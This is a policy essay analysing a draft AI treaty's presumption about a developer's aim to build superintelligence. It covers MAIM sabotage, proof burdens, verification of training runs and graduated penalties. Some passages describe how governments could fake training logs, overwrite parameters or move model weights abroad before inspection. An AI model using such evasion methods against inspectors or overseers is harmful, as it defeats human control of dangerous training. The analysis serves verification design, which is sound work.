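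The presumption would make it easier to frame the chatbot firm. A few forged chip invoices and doctored server logs might be enough, whereas without the presumption a forger would also have to fake a superintelligence project, with research plans and messages that matched what the staff were known to be doing. An outsider could also hack a poorly secured data centre and carry out a real illegal run on its chips, leaving inspectors with genuine evidence against the wrong people.

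Even with good evidence, governments choose whom to accuse. Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants, but most experts believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons for decades. Although Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so did not break it, neighbouring countries will doubt that the purpose of the rule is to limit nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would face the same suspicion if its two leading members kept the largest data centres.

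### Testing the safeguards

The drafters rely mainly on three safeguards against abuse: force must be a last resort, the attacker must publish a statement, and the Council will review the attack afterwards. Comparable requirements already applied to the attacks on Iran.

A state must exhaust peaceful alternatives before using force in self-defence. The United States claimed in its March 2026 letter to have done so, but Finucane points out that, according to the Omani mediators, technical talks were due to continue the following week. The United States decided for itself that diplomacy had failed. Article XII would also leave that decision to the attacking state, and the exception for "time-sensitive situations" would make it even easier to reach.

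States that use force in self-defence must also report it to the Security Council. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the burden of giving a legal justification falls "unequivocally" on the state using force. The reports on Iran helped by giving lawyers specific claims to criticise, and critics noticed when the government stopped relying on imminence. But the fuller statement came almost two months after the war began. MIRI's version would require less of the attacker, which could name the data centre and rely on the presumption to establish the developer's aim.

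A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution condemning its own use of force. MIRI's Council would have the same weakness, since the United States could block any finding that it had bombed the chatbot firm by mistake.

The drafters can fairly reply that powerful states will use force against threats they consider existential regardless of what a treaty allows, and that written rules might restrain them a little. This argument supports a treaty that sets conditions on force, but not a presumption that removes one of them.

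### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how deterrence might work without any such agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals can sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start with spying, go on to tampering and cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already roughly in this position, and recommend making the threats clearer and building data centres away from cities.

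MAIM does not require anyone to establish a developer's aim. A rival government might fear that the project will succeed and give its owner overwhelming power, or that the owner will lose control of it. The chatbot firm's good intentions would not remove either fear. MAIM openly bases the threat on the danger that the rival sees, which is more honest than presuming a purpose.

MAIM is less clear than MIRI's draft about where the danger begins for developers. MIRI's draft sets numerical limits that inspectors can check, while a government relying on MAIM has to guess what its rivals will tolerate. An ordinary software fault might look like an attack, and a country that expects sabotage will hide its chips, which makes its rivals more suspicious. Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it.

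Sabotage can also fall under the law on force when no aircraft are involved. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial guide to the law of cyberwarfare by international lawyers, records agreement that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreement about whether it was an armed attack. A government that secretly sabotages a training run will usually avoid the legal argument by denying involvement.

Under MAIM, a saboteur has a good reason to check its evidence, because a wrongly accused country may retaliate. Parties to MIRI's draft treaty would give up the right to retaliate against a Protective Action that met the treaty's conditions. Since a government taking such action would have less reason to fear the consequences, it should have to prove more before it attacks.

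## Rebutting the presumption: evidence, deadlines and degrees of consequence

Requiring more proof before an attack would prevent some mistakes, but a treaty also has to deal with developers who hide their work and refuse to explain it. A presumption can help with these developers if drafters keep the presumed fact modest, make suspicious conduct the trigger, and give honest developers a practical way to rebut it.

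### What the treaty presumes

MIRI's clause presumes a purpose. This makes some sense, because a developer set on superintelligence will probably try again after a fine, but a FLOP count is poor evidence of purpose.

Drafters could instead presume that the developer knew its training run posed a serious danger. This presumption follows more naturally from the conduct, since a firm that hides a large run during a worldwide ban can hardly claim that nobody warned it. It is also roughly true of the chatbot firm's managers. A firm that sincerely thought its model was harmless could offer as evidence the tests it ran during training and what it did about bad results.

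The mildest option is to presume only that the run was dangerous, regardless of what anyone intended or believed. The developer could rebut this by letting inspectors test the model. Scher and colleagues already let the Technical Body pause an approved run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", so treating an unapproved run as dangerous until someone has tested it is a small step. This presumption is enough to justify stopping a run, but it is a poor reason to punish anyone, because a careful developer can also end up with a dangerous model.

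### What triggers it

If the presumption required concealment as well as a breach of the compute limit, it would not apply to most accidents. This needn't make the accuser's job much harder, because an investigator who finds the run in an undeclared building, on chips bought through a front company, has evidence of both. The treaty should define concealment as a deliberate act, such as making a false declaration or tampering with a power meter. Otherwise, a lab that forgot to file a form would meet the requirement.

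A refused inspection is the easiest trigger to prove, but the refusal usually comes from the government. A firm that has offered its files shouldn't suffer because its government turned the inspectors away.

Repeated breaches look suspicious but partly reflect how many models a developer trains. Suppose each training run has a 1% chance of exceeding a limit by accident. A company with 200 runs a year has about a 60% chance of at least two breaches, while a lab with five runs has about a 0.1% chance. A second breach of the same kind after a warning is a better trigger than a count of breaches.

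### Who has to answer

A burden of production is easy to meet dishonestly, because a government with an intelligence service can quickly invent a product plan. A burden of persuasion is harder to meet with lies, but an honest developer with poor records will fail to meet it. A compromise is to require only some evidence, but of a kind that inspectors can check.

When a private firm carried out the run, its government should answer first, because the government is the party to the treaty and can search the firm's offices. If the government stops the run and hands over what it finds, any presumption about the firm should not extend to the government. Individual employees should bear no burden of proof.

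An illustrative clause might read:

> If a developer deliberately conceals an unauthorised training run above the limit, or refuses an inspection of it, the Technical Body shall presume that the developer knew the run posed a serious danger, unless the developer or its government produces contrary evidence that inspectors can check. No one may use this presumption to prove an aim to create superintelligence, to justify force or to convict a person of a crime.

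### Showing what a run was

Suppose the chatbot firm admits to a training run of 3×10^24 FLOP and says it produced an ordinary chatbot. The model has 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the firm says it trained on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the parameters times the tokens. This gives 3×10^24 FLOP, so the firm's figures are at least consistent.

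The firm would next produce its training logs. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of data, and the logs record the batches, the settings and the model's error. They could show that the firm used customer-service conversations, or that a team noticed an overshoot and stopped. But logs are easy to invent. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics, and none of their statistical detectors could tell these from honest runs.

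A developer can make its records harder to fabricate later by sending inspectors a hash of each file during training. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The inspectors learn almost nothing about the contents, but the developer can't swap in another file later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre, while the operator keeps the data in case inspectors ask for it. Such evidence would help a university that overshoots the limit during a declared run, but not a firm that hid its run, because sending the hashes would have revealed the run.

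Inspectors can also repeat parts of the training. Computers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the parameters and everything else needed to resume from that point. The inspectors choose segments at random after the developer has sent its hashes, load the checkpoint at the start of each one, repeat the steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer faked a share s of the segments, checking k of them finds at least one fake with a probability of

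1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 5% of items are fake, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are fake, inspectors need about 3,200 checks for a 96% chance. A small sample can still succeed by luck. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test in which an adversary faked one of twenty steps and a random draw of three included it, which would happen only 15% of the time.

Honest runs can fail this comparison too. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so even a correct calculation may not match exactly, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between hashes "proves nothing". Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences. Nguyen and colleagues did so and still rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, on models at least 100,000 times smaller than the firm's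 chatbot. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model whose developers fixed the order of every operation, so that anyone can repeat any training step exactly on ordinary hardware. A treaty could require a fixed order for approved runs, but a firm can't impose one on a run that has already finished.

A determined government could try to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes training code that secretly overwrites the parameters with values prepared earlier, and records combined from different runs. Inspectors could counter some of these tricks by requiring a random data order and checking that each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it, but other tricks may emerge.

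Even a perfect re-run of the training proves only that this code and data produced this model. It can't show why the firm wanted the model, or whether that model was the first stage of something larger. Testing the finished model shows what it can do, but *OVIG* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour does not establish how the developer trained it.

### Chips, data and people

Chip records come closest to proving that the firm did nothing else. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the run needed about 840,000 chip-hours. If the firm had its 390 chips for six months, they could have supplied 1.7 million, so the firm has to account for the other half, perhaps by showing that the chips were used to answer customers' questions or were switched off. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre's operator could keep a registry of chip activity and then argue that the unexplained chip-hours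 are too few for a violation.

Power meters alone can't settle this, because Baker and colleagues report that a chip's useful work can range from below 1% of its capacity to around 90%. A registry also covers only known chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner, and the firm can't prove that it has none of them.

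Data samples are better evidence of purpose. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present a method for checking exactly whether a training run used particular data, which they tested on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. Inspectors could use it to check whether the firm had trained its model on its own AI research. Finding that it had not would help the firm only slightly, because a general-purpose model's data rarely indicates a single purpose.

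Liu and Sharma write that the burden of proof belongs on the trainer. They are discussing science, where a researcher who can't prove a result loses some credibility. Their argument also supports asking a developer for its records, but it gives much less support for presuming that the developer's intent is dangerous.

Staff are still the best source of evidence about a developer's aim. Baker and colleagues say that those who would know about a violation include the managers who ordered it, the engineers who trained the model and anyone who had to deceive the monitoring equipment. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China interview researchers, but with the researcher's own government overseeing the interviews "to ensure no misconduct". This oversight protects researchers from foreign interrogators but may also frighten them into silence. Baker and colleagues suggest giving all employees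 private visits of equal length, so that nobody can tell who talked. Interviews may still not establish the aim, since even an honest engineer may not know what the executives planned.

The firm may have other useful evidence, such as loan applications that describe the product. A treaty should accept such evidence, whereas the foundry rule allows only a closed list of rebuttals. The treaty could also list a few records that always suffice, so that developers know what to keep.

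### Trade secrets and military secrets

Much of this evidence is what the firm least wants a rival to see, and some inspectors would work for rival governments. One option is to re-run the training in a data centre both sides trust, using tests that show only whether the developer complied. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and none is ready. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proposals for certifying statistical properties of the training data without revealing any examples.

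A firm can hardly appeal the result of a confidential test if all it receives is the answer "no". An independent reviewer should be able to examine the reasons in private and tell the firm enough to respond. Governments could also turn these tools to harmful ends, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns.

A government may refuse to show anyone a military system, sometimes for good reason. MIRI's draft requires operators to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify, and the same rule would work here. It would stop any current training without revealing a secret, but it wouldn't show what the chips had been used for earlier. The government would then have to choose between keeping its secret and dispelling suspicion about that earlier use, and the treaty should not treat its silence as proof of the worst explanation.

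### When the records are gone

A treaty could reasonably require developers to keep old checkpoints, which they often delete. With common settings, each checkpoint of the firm's model would take up about 600 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them would need 6,000 terabytes. At the drive price that Baker and colleagues quote, $90 for two terabytes, that storage would cost about $270,000, or roughly 2% of the price of the chips.

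Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the records may include medical or classified data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for a short time, perhaps only days if nothing looks wrong. That is sensible for routine checks, but a firm that follows the advice will no longer have the data if someone accuses it a year later. The treaty should specify how long developers must keep each type of record, and nobody should infer anything from a file lost after that date. But deleting files after receiving an accusation should count against whoever did it.

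Suppose a fire destroys the firm's checkpoints. Repeating the run on 390 chips would take another three months, and the result would not match the original model, because even honest runs produce different parameters when they start from different random points. The firm would have to rely on the finished model, its invoices and testimony from its staff. That may be enough to meet a burden of production, but under a burden of persuasion the firm could easily lose because of the fire.

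Complete records can also mislead. A government that controls the data centre and the system that certifies its logs can produce flawless records for a run that never happened. Inspectors should compare the logs with evidence the government doesn't control, such as foreign suppliers' sales records.

### From a pause to the use of force

The required proof should increase with the harm that a mistake would do. An illustrative scale might look like this:

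| What the accuser has established | What the treaty allows |
|---|---|
| Credible evidence of an unauthorised run above the limit | Questions, an order to keep all records and a pause of up to 14 days |
| The run itself, as more likely than not | A longer halt, inspection and secure storage of the model |
| The run and deliberate concealment or refusal, with no checkable answer | Sanctions, loss of AI chips and closer monitoring |
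| An aim to create superintelligence, proved without the presumption | Prison after a criminal trial; force only if it is also necessary and otherwise lawful |

Baker and colleagues propose a similar progression for ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification through closer investigation to switching off some or all of the accused party's data centres. They also suggest imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, so that nobody can get away with a major violation by committing many small, ambiguous ones. This might work for chip quotas, but it would be indefensible for prison sentences, because nobody should be imprisoned on partial evidence, even for a shorter term.

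The last row of the table will satisfy few people who fear superintelligence. A government might admit that its training run is dangerous, refuse to stop and truthfully say that it only wants a better chatbot. The treaty would then authorise sanctions but not force, even if the model could kill everyone. Drafters who find this unacceptable could add a separate rule allowing force after proof of an extreme danger and a refusal to stop. Defining that danger would be hard, but they would not have to pretend to know the government's intent.

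### Deadlines, and the danger of waiting

MIRI's draft allows five days for an explanation, which is enough to describe a run but may not be enough to verify one. Suppose the firm divided its run into 10,000 equal segments, each taking 390 chips about 13 minutes. Rerunning 60 segments would take those chips about 13 hours, but a trusted cluster of 16 chips would need about 13 days.

A better timetable would set separate deadlines for stopping the training run and judging it. The firm would halt training and preserve its records immediately, admit inspectors within 24 hours and give a first explanation within five days. It would then have 30 days to produce its evidence.

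People who expect superintelligence soon will object that a month's delay could be fatal. An effective pause mostly answers this objection, because a model that isn't running can't attack anyone. But the firm could copy the finished model before the pause. At two bytes per parameter, a 50-billion-parameter model takes up 100 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can send abroad in about 13 minutes. MIRI's draft allows searches of people and vehicles leaving a suspected site during the 24 hours before inspectors enter. It should also require the site to disconnect from the internet immediately.

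If the government refuses to pause the run, it should lose the longer deadlines, and fact-finders could report within days on whatever evidence they have. A refusal also gives other states good reason to fear further delay. The report should still distinguish what the fact-finders know about the run from what they are guessing about its purpose.

### Who decides, and who pays for mistakes

MIRI's draft requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors, which is a good start. But the inspectors report to the Executive Council, whose two initial members also run their own investigations. A neutral panel could instead review the evidence, with members drawn by lot from an agreed list of experts, excluding citizens of the accuser and the accused. It would report separately on the size of the run, any concealment and the developer's explanation, and leave the choice of penalty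 to the Council. Cankaya and colleagues similarly separate collecting evidence, replaying it and judging whether the activity was lawful.

The United States and China would probably refuse to be bound by such a panel. They might accept one that only publishes its findings. Even then, a government would find it harder to justify sanctions after the panel reported that the evidence was weak.

An emergency pause should end after 14 days unless people who did not order it confirm it. The accused should also be able to reopen a case when new evidence turns up, because a lost log may reappear and verification methods will improve.

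Neither the draft's dispute procedure nor its article on Protective Actions provides compensation for mistakes. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rate Baker and colleagues assume, pausing the firm's cluster costs about $19,000 a day in lost computing. If the run turned out to be lawful, the treaty's budget could easily cover a 14-day pause. Pausing 100,000 chips would cost nearly $5 million a day, so the parties would need a larger fund or insurance. Accusers should pay only if they acted in bad faith, because otherwise poorer countries would be afraid to report suspected violations. A developer that did break the limit should be cleared of any worse accusation that was wrong, but should receive no money.

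### Four invented cases

The table applies each device to the aim of creating superintelligence, with compute as the only trigger, as in MIRI's clause. The university had approval for a smaller run and kept open records. The firm adapted an old model to legal work using 2×10^23 FLOP, twice the limit for such training. The third developer is a government that says its project is a military secret. The non-party announced its run in advance and has published its plans.

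| Case | Permitted inference | Burden of production | Burden of persuasion | Irrebuttable presumption | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University overshoots at 1.3×10^24 FLOP | No reasonable basis for the aim | Logs and approved plan are enough | Probably clears itself | Treated as seeking superintelligence | Liable for the overshoot, unless reasonable care is a defence |
| Firm fine-tunes an old model past its limit | Very weak | Contracts and data samples are enough | Probably clears itself | Treated as seeking superintelligence | Liable for the breach |
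| State hides a run of 5×10^25 FLOP | Reasonable only with other evidence | Loses if it offers nothing to check | Almost certainly loses | Treated as seeking superintelligence | Responsible for the breach |
| Non-party trains openly above the limit | Depends on its stated plans | Published plans are enough, unless they announce the aim | Uncertain | Parties treat it as seeking superintelligence | No liability, since it never accepted the limit |

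The university's breach is easy to repair. If it saved a checkpoint just below 10^24 FLOP, it can return to that version and delete everything saved after it while inspectors watch. The illustrative clause would not apply, because the university did not hide or refuse anything.

Inspectors can compare the firm's adapted model with the original. If the adapted model is better at drafting contracts but no better at hacking or AI research, the run was probably harmless. The firm still broke the limit and may owe a fine, but its data and customers explain why it did the run.

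The secret state project would need about two months on 10,000 H100s. A facility that size draws roughly 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the lower end of what satellites reliably detect, so accusers might well find it. The government could offer to re-run segments in a trusted data centre without revealing the model's purpose. That might confirm the size of the run, but it would not rebut a presumption that the government knew of the danger. To rebut that presumption, the government could produce safety tests from the time and let inspectors confirm them on the model. If it offers nothing, sanctions follow. A strike would require independent evidence of the aim, such as intercepted plans or several consistent witnesses. The most serious drawback of requiring such proof is that a government that keeps its secrets well could escape this part of the treaty.

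A country that hasn't joined the treaty has broken no promise. Other countries can refuse to sell it chips, usually without needing a finding about its motives, but their treaty can't make an attack on it lawful. If its leaders have said publicly that they want superintelligence, those statements are better evidence of its purpose than any FLOP count, and the accusers don't need a presumption.
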